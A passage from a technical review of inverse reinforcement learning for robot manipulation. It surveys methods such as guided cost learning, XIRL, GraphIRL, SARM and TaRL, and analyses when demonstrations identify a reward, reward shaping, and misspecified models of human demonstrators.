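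The algorithm also selects the features. The designer supplies a list of candidates, and the algorithm fits their weights with an added penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1 regularisation). The penalty rises as steeply at a weight of 0.01 as at a weight of 1, so a feature that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero. The optimisation problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

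Kalakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to two problems. The first was choosing the arm's posture. Six joints are generally enough to put a gripper at a given position and angle, so an arm with seven can hold the same grasp with its elbow high or low, and the learned cost function determines which posture it takes. The second was learning a cost function for whole trajectories, which a motion planner then used for grasping and manipulation. A project page of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows a demonstration for each problem, with a person guiding the arm first into a preferred posture for grasping a flashlight and then through the full movement from its home position to the grasp.

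The reward's inputs are the features on the designer's list, and the L1 penalty tends to leave a short set of weights that a person could read. Kalakrishnan and colleagues cite as their main evidence that their method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. That supports the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the method selected the features the teacher cared about. The penalty also can't select a relevant feature that the designer left off the list.

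The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a later method that copes with noisy or incomplete demonstrations by treating IRL as a search for policies. This lets the robot move gradually from imitating an expert to teaching itself. *Inverse KKT* learns costs for motions with strict constraints, such as keeping the hand on a surface. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the best motion under such constraints must satisfy.

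### Placing a plate and pouring almonds

Guided cost learning, the 2016 method that improves the reward and the policy together, replaced hand-picked features with a neural network. Finn and colleagues tested it on a PR2 robot, controlling its seven-joint arm by setting the motor torques 20 times a second for five seconds. They chose two tasks for which a cost is hard to write by hand. One was placing a plate. When they wrote a cost for it themselves, the robot moved fast and aggressively, and it cracked a plate.

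For the plate task, people guided the arm through 20 demonstrations that ended at nine positions along a 43 cm rack. The robot then had to learn to use a tenth position between these. The network's inputs were the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the target, and a run counted as successful if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

The pouring task used 30 demonstrations, each with the target cup at a different place on the table. The robot did not receive the cup's position. Instead, a separate network compressed camera images into two feature points, which became inputs to the reward along with the gripper's position and velocity. Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measured the percentage that reached the target cup.

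"Guided Cost Learning" compares its method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method, and tests the learned reward in two ways. The first test uses the policy that the robot learned alongside the reward, and the second trains a new policy from scratch on the finished reward.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Policy learned with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
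|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler reward without learned features | 0% | 0% | – |

The almond results weaken the argument that rewards transfer better than policies. On this harder task, the policy trained jointly with the reward poured most of the almonds into the cup, but a new policy trained on the finished reward could not. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex skills the learned costs tend to account for the demonstrations only locally. Their remedy is to rerun IRL for each new cup position, keep the resulting policy and discard the cost.

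Finn and colleagues judged the rewards on the real robot by the behaviour they produced, without examining what the networks had learned. Training a new policy on a learned reward is a stricter test than checking the policy learned alongside it, because the original policy can succeed with help from the training process even when the reward is poor. The penalties added to the training also mattered. In the simulated peg task, the arm failed to insert the peg without the penalty on abrupt changes in cost.

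### Measuring progress in videos

XIRL, short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, avoids the problem of different bodies by ignoring the demonstrator's actions. It learns from videos how close a scene is to the finished task. Zakka and colleagues train a neural network φ that turns each image into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers, so that images from the same phase of a task get similar embeddings regardless of who is performing it. Nobody has to mark which phases match. The training method, temporal cycle-consistency, finds them in four steps:

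1. Take a frame from one video, say frame 40, and compute its embedding.
2. Find its counterpart in a second video of the same task. This is a weighted average of the second video's embeddings, with each frame weighted by the exponential of minus its squared distance from the embedding of frame 40.
3. Use the same type of weights to match this average to the frames of the first video, and calculate the expected frame number. Suppose it is 43.
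4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, which is (43 − 40)² = 9 here.

A network that gave every image the same embedding would do badly, because the return trip would be equally likely to end at any frame and the expected frame number would always be the middle of the video. In a video of 100 frames, a trip starting at frame 10 would have a squared error of about 40² = 1,600. For trips to end where they started, the network has to represent things that change in the same order in all the videos, such as how many objects have reached the goal.

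After training, Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos to get a goal embedding g. The reward for a state s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ is a scaling constant. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to resemble the end of the demonstrations. Its only input is an image.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a two-dimensional simulation of sweeping, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a target zone. Three of the agents were sticks of different lengths and the fourth was a gripper. The longest stick could sweep all the debris at once and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. XIRL was trained on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three agents, and the remaining agent learned much faster from the resulting reward than from other learned rewards. Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from real videos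 of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated Sawyer arm, but they had not yet trained a policy on a real robot.

Zakka and colleagues also plotted XIRL's learned reward over successful and failed demonstrations next to the simulator's true reward, and judged the two to be highly correlated. In one failure, an arm collided with a drawer instead of opening it. The true reward stayed at zero, but XIRL gave partial credit for approaching the drawer. That credit makes learning easier, but it also means a rising reward is not evidence that the drawer is opening.

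Averaging over the last frames makes sense only if the demonstrations end in success. If a third of them ended with debris outside the zone, the goal embedding would shift towards an unfinished task. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the case where some demonstrators don't complete the task.

In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) identify another weakness of XIRL. It measures progress much less well when the videos don't look like the robot's surroundings. Their method, GraphIRL, therefore removes appearance before learning begins. A detector trained on YouTube videos draws a box around each hand and object, and GraphIRL keeps only the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres. A network combines these numbers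 for each object and each pair of objects into one embedding. GraphIRL uses the same training method and form of reward as XIRL.

Kumar and colleagues used 256 videos of people for a reaching task, 198 for pushing a cube and 162 for putting a peg in a box. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real xArm, with 15 trials for each task and method.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-designed reward | GraphIRL |
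|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Push | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Peg in box | 6% | 60% | 53% |

GraphIRL was clearly better than XIRL and about as good as the hand-designed reward. It had two more successes than the hand-designed reward on pushing and one fewer on each of the other tasks. These differences are small, since a single trial changes the success rate by about 7 percentage points. The learned reward was used only for training in simulation, with bounding boxes calculated from the simulator's object positions as input. On the real robot, the finished policy worked from camera images.

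Kumar and colleagues inspected the reward by plotting it for two successes and one failure per task. When the arm failed to push the cube, GraphIRL's reward showed no progress, while XIRL's wrongly showed some. In the failed peg attempt, GraphIRL's estimate of progress rose until the peg went into the table, then stopped rising. Nine episodes are a small sample, but the inputs guarantee that the reward can't depend on colour or texture, because the network receives only boxes and distances. The reward also can't depend on how firmly the gripper holds an object, and the network that combines the boxes is still uninterpretable.

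### Progress and preference

XIRL and GraphIRL both have "inverse reinforcement learning" in their names, but neither infers a reward the way the algorithms in the previous section do. Those algorithms look for a reward that would make the teacher's behaviour more likely than the alternatives. XIRL and GraphIRL align videos and then define the reward as closeness to the goal, without comparing the demonstrator's behaviour to other possible behaviour.

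The difference matters when a teacher carries a mug around a laptop. An IRL algorithm with a feature for distance to the laptop would give that feature a higher weight. A progress measure instead learns to assign 0% to the start, about 50% to the point halfway around the laptop and 100% to the goal. If the robot's reward at each step is the progress made in that step, the detour and the direct route over the laptop both earn a total of 100%. With discounting, this reward becomes the potential-based shaping used in adversarial IRL, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

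XIRL instead rewards closeness to the goal at every step, so the robot earns more reward by arriving early. That could favour the route that passes over the laptop. The network might give images of that route low values because they look unlike the training videos, but it might also give them high values. A progress measure is therefore good for recognising what a finished task looks like, but much less reliable for identifying what the person was avoiding on the way.

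### Inferring a reward from body keypoints

Asali and Doshi (2024), in *Visual IRL for Human-Like Robotic Manipulation*, also start from videos of people, but they do infer a reward. A depth camera records someone working, and existing vision software finds the person's joints and the objects. The state consists of the positions of the wrist and the object being handled, plus a label for the object, such as "blemished" or "unblemished" for an onion. An action is the wrist's movement between two time steps. Adversarial IRL then learns a reward and a policy from these states and actions.

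The policy specifies where the wrist should go, but a robot arm has different joints and proportions from a human one. Asali and Doshi convert the wrist position into robot joint angles in three steps. One network predicts the person's hip, shoulder and elbow positions from the wrist position. A fixed mapping turns the human joint angles into initial angles for the corresponding robot joints. An optimiser then adjusts these angles until the gripper is within a centimetre of its target, with a penalty for moving far from the human-like posture.

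In tests of the system, a seven-joint Sawyer arm sorted onions and a six-joint KUKA arm emptied coloured bottles into containers, with each robot handling 40 objects. Sorting an onion took 14.8 seconds on average, compared with 30.9 seconds with a standard path planner, and the joints turned through far smaller angles. But the planner was following the same learned policy, so these figures measure the benefit of mapping the human posture and provide little evidence about the reward.

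In a separate evaluation of the learning, over ten onion-sorting trials, the learned policy's actions matched the expert's 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a Bayesian method that used discrete states. This also measures behaviour, and Asali and Doshi did not report examining which positions or labels the reward favoured. They describe the reward as disentangled from the training environment, but their formula has a single function f(s, a) and leaves out the separate state score that Fu and colleagues introduced for this purpose. The reward could therefore produce the wrong behaviour if the bin were somewhere else.

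### Predicting stages of a T-shirt fold

Progress in folding a T-shirt is hard to measure by distance to a single goal, because the shirt has to become flat before it becomes small. Folding time also varies. Some methods label each video frame with the fraction of the video that has elapsed, but Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SARM* that a fully flattened shirt can then get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

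In their alternative, people mark where each subtask begins and ends, and each subtask is worth as much progress as its average share of the time across all the videos. Suppose that flattening takes 50% of the time on average, folding 40% and putting the shirt away 10%. A frame halfway through folding has a progress of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, whether this shirt took 20 seconds or two minutes to flatten.

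SARM learns to predict these labels from recent camera frames and the robot's joint states. One part of the network predicts the current stage, and another uses that prediction to estimate progress within the stage. Training also includes clips that run forwards and then backwards, so that the network learns to recognise a shirt being unfolded. Chen and colleagues contrast this supervised approach with IRL, which they criticise for having difficulty identifying the reward and being sensitive to incomplete observations.

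In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues use SARM's output to improve behavioural cloning rather than training a policy to maximise it. For each short segment of a demonstration, SARM predicts how much progress the next movements make. Segments with large gains get full weight in training, those with small gains usually get less, and those that lose progress get none.

The researchers applied this method to 200 hours of demonstrations on a pair of remotely controlled arms. Starting from a flattened shirt, the resulting policy succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 for ordinary behavioural cloning. Starting from a crumpled shirt, it succeeded in 8 of 12, compared with none. Replacing SARM with an earlier progress predictor, ReWiND, reduced the successes to 6 from a flattened shirt and 3 from a crumpled one. The quality of the predictions therefore affected the policy, even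 though the policy was not trained to maximise them.

Chen and colleagues also checked the predictions directly, which most of the earlier projects did not do. On held-out demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009, about half that of ReWiND. They also ran policies on the real robot and collected 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. SARM's progress curves classified 35 of the 36 runs correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND. This classification was a little easier than it sounds, because the cut-off between partial success and failure was the median of the predictions for the unsuccessful runs. Leaving out the reversed clips lowered SARM's number of correct classifications to 30, mostly because the network overestimated progress in runs that went wrong.

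These checks compare SARM with human labels of progress, which cover only part of what people want from a robot. The annotators also marked serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, but Chen and colleagues excluded the trajectories with these mistakes. The network therefore had no examples showing that a fold is worse if the arm hits the table along the way.

### Learning from touch

Cameras often can't show whether a grasp is firm, because the fingers hide the point of contact. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns a reward from touch sensors on a gripper's two fingers. Each sensor maps how its surface deforms in three dimensions. A network takes readings from up to 16 moments in the attempt so far and predicts how much of the task is complete.

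TaRL also predicts progress. In a successful demonstration, the target at step t is t/T, where T is the length of the demonstration. As in SARM, Wu and colleagues add reversed clips, in which progress falls. They also include failed demonstrations with a target of zero at every step, so even a perfect grasp gets no credit if the attempt later fails.

Wu and colleagues multiply the tactile reward by a small factor, between 0.175 and 0.2 in simulation, and add it to an ordinary task reward. With 200 successful and 800 failed demonstrations, this raised success on threading a nut in simulation from 34% to 56%. On a real SO101 arm, they trained the reward on 40 successes and 40 failures, then trained policies on a fixed set of 180 recorded attempts. Success rose from 37% to 97% at picking up a cube, but by only 10 percentage points at inserting a peg.

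They also examined the reward itself. Its predictions were much higher for successful attempts than for unsuccessful ones, even with objects in new positions, where a camera-based reward trained on the same demonstrations failed. They then plotted the visual and tactile rewards during one successful gear assembly. The visual reward stopped rising when the gripper reached the gear, while the tactile reward kept rising through the contact phases until the task was complete. This helps explain why the two work well together, but it doesn't show which patterns of deformation the network responds to.

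Wu and colleagues call the tactile term a shaping reward, but they add the predicted progress itself instead of its discounted change, so it is not potential-based shaping and can change which behaviour is best. Depending on how the task reward is scaled and when an attempt ends, an arm might earn more reward by holding a promising grasp for longer than necessary.

Processing the sensor data also removes information about the overall size of the deformation. To help the reward generalise, Wu and colleagues divide all the maps in a sequence by the largest deformation in that sequence. Two attempts with the same pattern of contact therefore get the same tactile reward, even if one deforms the sensors twice as much throughout. This may not matter for a metal nut, but an arm carrying a paper cup would need some other part of its reward to penalise squeezing too hard.

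## Do demonstrations single out one reward?

Demonstrations usually do not single out one reward, even if the recordings are unlimited and the teacher behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes. The two-path example shows the problem. Path A had length 1 and closeness 1 to the laptop, path B had length 2 and closeness 0, and the teacher took B 80% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL fitted a weight of 0.69 on length and −0.69 on closeness. Taken literally, the positive weight on length means that the teacher likes long paths. A more natural reading is that the teacher dislikes the extra distance but accepts it to avoid the laptop.

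The demonstrations can't distinguish these readings. Let w1 be the weight on length and w2 the weight on closeness. The predicted shares depend only on the difference between the two total rewards:

R(B) − R(A) = 2w1 − (w1 + w2) = w1 − w2.

The teacher takes B four times as often as A, so B's reward must exceed A's by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Every pair of weights that gives this difference fits the demonstrations perfectly. The pairs predict different choices once the arm has another option, such as a path D that also avoids the laptop but has length 4.

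| Weights (length, closeness) | Literal meaning | Share of B when only A and B exist | Share of D when the arm can also take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0) | Likes length, ignores the laptop | 80% | 93% |
| (0.69, −0.69) | Likes length, avoids the laptop | 80% | 76% |
| (0, −1.39) | Ignores length, avoids the laptop | 80% | 44% |
| (−1, −2.39) | Dislikes length, avoids the laptop | 80% | 10% |

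A robot that picks the path with the highest reward would take the long detour under the fitted weights and path B under the last pair.

The algorithm arrived at (0.69, −0.69) because it started from (0, 0) and each step changed the two weights by equal and opposite amounts. From (−2, −2) it would have ended at about (−1.31, −2.69), where the weight on length has the opposite sign. The L1 penalty that Kalakrishnan and colleagues use to select features doesn't help either. In each of the first three pairs in the table, the absolute values add up to 1.39, so the penalty is the same for all three. The last pair is the most plausible description of the teacher, but its penalty is larger because its absolute values add up to 3.39.

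More recordings of A and B would only make the 80% estimate more precise. Path C from the earlier example wouldn't help, because its features are halfway between those of A and B. We could instead add a path E with length 2 and closeness 1, which passes as close to the laptop as A but takes longer. Since R(E) − R(A) = w1, we can estimate the weight on length alone from choices between these two paths. If the teacher chooses E over A 27% of the time, then w1 = ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, and the earlier choices give w2 ≈ −2.39. If the teacher chooses E 67% of the time, the original fit was right and the teacher does like long paths.

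### Changes that leave behaviour the same

In the two-path example, a well-chosen third path removes the ambiguity. Other ambiguities are more general and affect any task.

The simplest change is to add a constant to the reward at every step. If all trajectories have the same number of steps, as in the coffee task of Merker and colleagues, this raises every total equally and leaves their ranking the same. But if the robot can finish early, a large enough bonus per step means it gets more total reward by taking longer.

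Researchers often give a constant reward as the standard example of ambiguity because it makes every policy optimal. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this example is misleading for maximum entropy methods. Under a constant reward, a maximum entropy model predicts that the teacher takes A and B equally often, so observing B 80% of the time rules out a constant reward.

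Similarly, doubling all the weights doesn't change which path is best, but in the maximum entropy model it raises the predicted share of B from 80% to 94%. The demonstrations therefore determine the scale only because the model fixes in advance how consistently people choose. Someone with weights twice as large who chooses half as consistently would produce the same demonstrations. Large weights can therefore reflect either strong preferences or just consistent choices.

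Potential-based shaping, which AIRL builds into its training, is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory s0, s1, …, sT, the discounted total of the added terms is

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + … = γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0).

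The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If the task goes on indefinitely, the last term vanishes because γ^T shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the last term vanishes as long as the final state has a potential of zero. This leaves only −Φ(s0), which is the same for every trajectory from that starting state, so their ranking doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can make the robot behave suboptimally unless one knows more about the environment.

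Shaping can make a reward look very strange. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 when the mug of hot coffee is above the laptop and 0 otherwise. The shaping terms add 4.5 to the reward when the robot moves the mug over the laptop and subtract 5 when it moves the mug away. The subtraction comes at least one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if the mug leaves immediately. If the mug stays, each extra step subtracts 0.5, and the discounted total is still zero. The robot therefore behaves exactly as before, but a plot of the reward for each movement would show a large bonus for moving the mug over the laptop.

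### What a single environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. They assume a teacher who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL, and an observer who already knows the teacher's policy π and the effects of every action. Every reward that fits then has the form

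R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The function v gives the value of each state, meaning the future reward that the teacher expects from there, including the entropy bonus. The observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives a reward that produces the same policy.

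Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 unknown values. The policy provides only 4 independent numbers per state, or 40 in total, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 10 of the 50 remain undetermined.

When v = 0, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which is high for whatever the teacher usually does. This reward describes someone who never thinks ahead and enjoys each movement for its own sake. Another choice of v might describe someone who only wants the mug to reach the coaster, but both people would move the mug in exactly the same way.

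Cao and colleagues tested whether demonstrations single out one reward by using a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions and fitting a reward from six starting points. The fits reproduced the policy almost exactly but did not recover the true reward. Sampling error can't explain the mismatch, because the algorithm had the exact policy and transition probabilities.

The problem remains for real arms, which have continuous joint angles instead of ten states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. With fixed dynamics and starting conditions, demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and up to changes to the reward in situations the expert never encounters. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this limitation comes from the model itself, so a better estimator can't overcome it.

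Kim and colleagues separate the problem into two parts. The first is whether demonstrations determine the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant. They prove that this holds for maximum entropy models when the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible outcome. As with A and B, the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities gives the difference between their total rewards.

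The second part is whether these totals determine the reward of each step. They may not, just as you can work out only the combined price of bread and milk from grocery receipts if the two always appear together. Kim and colleagues write the problem as a system of linear equations. Each row lists how many times one possible trajectory uses each combination of state and action. The trajectories must be varied enough for the equations to have only one solution.

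A deadline can provide that variety. Suppose the teacher has a fixed number of steps, the reward function is the same at every step, and the observer knows the reward for each final state. Shaping would then change the teacher's choices as time runs out, because γ^T Φ(sT) no longer vanishes. Cao and colleagues prove that when actions have deterministic outcomes, the reward is determined up to a constant if the arm can stay still in its starting state and the deadline allows at least one more step than the arm needs to reach the farthest state. The observer also needs enough demonstrations to see how choices change with the time remaining, and a few dozen may not be enough.

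When outcomes are random, demonstrations may not identify the reward, because people reveal what they want only where their actions make a difference. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a random state, with all states equally likely. One state has a reward 10 higher than every other state's, but nothing the teacher does makes reaching it more likely, so the best maximum entropy policy is to act at random. A constant reward leads to the same policy, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards.

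### Demonstrations in several environments

A second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues consider two teachers with the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. Each teacher's policy determines the reward up to an arbitrary function of the state, v for the first teacher and ṽ for the second, and the two functions must give the same reward. In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, this requirement gives 50 equations, one for each state-action pair, in 20 unknowns, the values of v and ṽ at each state.

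The equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. The exact condition is that

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

can hold only when w or w̃ is constant. (The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment.) In other words, no shaping that really varies between states can look the same in both environments.

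When Cao and colleagues repeated their numerical test with policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, all six starting points led to the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as with one discount factor. Human teachers can't adopt a chosen discount factor on request, so on a real arm it is more practical to change the dynamics, for instance by blocking a route, locking a joint or using a heavier mug. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too similar, the equations are poorly conditioned, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

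In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. They distinguish superficial differences in how a reward is written from ambiguity that arises because the learner has seen too few environments. If the learner can use any environment, the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states. A laboratory can't build arbitrary environments, so they also give a method for choosing well from a limited selection.

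A robot may not need to recover the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that the learned reward transfers, even when they don't fully identify the reward. The learned reward would then produce the right behaviour in other environments, though its individual values could still be misleading.

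### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL's state-only reward can remove the ambiguity without a second environment. Fu and colleagues prove that this reward matches the true reward up to a constant if two conditions hold.

The first condition is that the true reward also depends only on the state. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can then differ only by γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next state. This difference can't depend on the action, because neither reward does. So if moving left, moving right and staying still lead to three different positions, those positions must have the same potential.

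The second condition, decomposability, extends this argument to every state. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of these links connect all the states, every state must have the same potential, and the shaping term reduces to a constant. An arm that can stay still in any position usually meets this condition, because from each position it can either stay or move to a neighbouring one, which links the two.

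A machine that strictly alternates between picking up mugs and putting them down does not meet this condition. With γ = 0.9, suppose someone adds 1 to the reward in every picking state and subtracts 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 in every placing state. Each subtraction comes one step after an addition and cancels it after discounting, so the machine behaves as before. The altered reward still depends only on the state, but it makes putting mugs down look undesirable.

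Later work has tightened these conditions. Cao and colleagues note that linked states aren't enough, because nothing can be learned from the teacher's choices if only one action is available. They prove that linked states are necessary and sufficient if actions have deterministic outcomes, or if each state offers at least as many independent actions as possible next states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases where decomposability holds but AIRL cannot recover the reward, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

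The requirement that the true reward depend only on the state is the more serious limitation for manipulation. People may care about how the arm moves as well as where the mug is, for example by preferring gentle motor commands. Demonstrations can partly test whether the requirement holds. Cao and colleagues derive equations that have a solution only if some state-only reward fits the policy. In a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, there would be 40 equations for 10 unknowns, so most policies would fail. But a policy that passes could still come from a teacher who cares about actions, because shaping can turn a state-only reward into one that depends on them.

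### When is the ambiguity harmless?

This ambiguity may not matter if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this idea precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. By their test, the ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. They then calculate which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person providing it.

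| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal teacher | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the teacher goes. Rewards elsewhere are almost unconstrained |
| Demonstrations by a teacher who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, redistribution between outcomes, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Exact total rewards for complete trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
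| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy choices between short pieces of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps |

Noise in a person's choices helps in the last two rows because how often they prefer one option shows how much better it is. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order of the options.

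If the robot stays in the same environment and only needs an optimal policy, the reply holds for nearly all the data in the table, so someone who wants the arm to repeat one task in one fixed cell has little reason to worry about shaping. Skalse and colleagues find one notable exception, perfectly consistent comparisons. These give only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile when outcomes are random.

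A change in the dynamics can make the ambiguity harmful. Redistribution between outcomes, in the second row, applies to rewards that depend on what happens after an action. In the earlier example, a push succeeds half the time and earns 4 for success and 0 for failure, an average of 2. Swapping the two rewards gives the same average, so no demonstrations with this gripper could distinguish the two versions. If a better gripper succeeded 90% of the time, the average would be 3.6 under the original reward and 0.4 under the swapped one. A robot that could also earn 1 by leaving the object alone would then push under the original reward but not under the swapped one.

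Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, rewards that fit the original data perfectly can take any average values in the new environment. Any guarantee of good behaviour there must then come from how the algorithm chooses among those rewards. The result depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome, because a reward that depends only on the state and action cannot be redistributed across outcomes.

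Such a reward can still contain shaping from the old environment. Suppose the coaster is to the right, and the reward is −0.15 for moving left and 0 for moving right, as in the earlier AIRL example. A box then blocks the way, so the only route to the coaster starts with a move to the left. Under the learned reward, the arm can keep pushing against the box for a total of 0, while the detour has a negative total. This happens because the shaping for each action is based on where that action led in the old layout. If the reward had stored Φ separately and applied it to the actual next state, the shaping terms would still cancel in the new layout.

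Fu and colleagues observed this failure in simulation. In their maze, the route to the goal passed to the left of a wall during training and to the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that also depended on actions favored the old route, which was now blocked.

They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130, while a policy copied from the original ant by GAIL scored −59. The learned reward therefore preserved the goal of moving forward, but training on the true reward worked better, scoring 316. These tasks are simulated locomotion and navigation, so they provide no direct evidence about manipulation.

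A learned reward can also fail when new objects appear, even if the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the designer adds closeness to a vase as a third feature in the two-path example, but the room had no vase during the demonstrations. The feature is zero on both paths, so its demonstrated and predicted averages always match, and the algorithm never changes its initial weight. If that weight was zero, a robot using this reward would carry the mug straight over a vase whenever that path was slightly better in other respects.

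### What this means for reading a reward

The zero weight on vases could mean that the teacher doesn't care about them or, just as plausibly, that the teacher never had a chance to show that they do. An engineer can't tell which from the list of weights alone, so the list needs to come with some account of which weights the demonstrations could have changed.

Features that always vary together create a similar problem. Suppose a notepad lies beside the laptop in every demonstration, so closeness to the notepad always equals closeness to the laptop. Starting from zero weights, maximum entropy IRL returns weights of 0.46 on length, −0.46 on the laptop and −0.46 on the notepad. The teacher appears to care equally about both objects. The weight on length has also fallen from 0.69, although only the designer's list of features has changed.

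When a neural network represents the reward, researchers often plot a heat map that colours each state or movement by its learned reward. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. The heat map of a reward that depended only on the state matched the truth. When the learned reward also depended on actions, the map showed a shaped pattern instead, and this reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random after the dynamics changed. Someone who saw only the second map could easily have mistaken the structure of the environment for the teacher's preferences.

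Some measures of the distance between two rewards are unaffected by shaping and scaling, but they need a reference reward, which a user inspecting a new robot doesn't have.

Kim and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that IRL gives no meaningful understanding of the person if many very different rewards fit equally well. In the two-path example, every fitting reward makes B worth 1.39 more than A, which is a real fact about the teacher under the model's assumptions. The rewards differ only in how much of that gap comes from length and how much from the laptop. Bayesian IRL can show this if its prior is broad enough, because its samples would be spread along the line w1 − w2 ≈ 1.39, with some positive and some negative weights on length. An engineer could then see that the sign of the length weight is still undetermined, and ask the teacher to choose between A and E before the arm carries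 any coffee.

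## What if the demonstrator does not behave as the algorithm assumes?

A choice between paths A and E reveals the sign of the length weight only if the teacher chooses in the way the algorithm assumes. Most IRL algorithms assume noisy rationality, meaning that people usually pick good options, sometimes pick worse ones and rarely pick terrible ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write this assumption for a person guiding an arm as

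P(τ) = exp(−β C(τ)) / Σ exp(−β C(τ′)).

Here C(τ) is the cost of a trajectory, which is the negative of its reward, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have produced. The parameter β sets how consistent the person is. If two trajectories differ in cost by 1, the person takes the lower-cost one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues sets β to 1.

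The formula allows only for mistakes without a pattern, but people guiding an arm tend to err repeatedly in the same direction. If the arm's elbow is stiff or close to its limit, for example, they will take whichever route is easier to push. They may also err because they lack skill. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that someone operating an arm may act badly because the controls or the robot's dynamics are unfamiliar, and the robot may then infer the wrong goal. They also cite studies in which people underestimated the inertia of moving objects and overestimated their own control over chance events.

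People can be short-sighted too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although the person never compared them.

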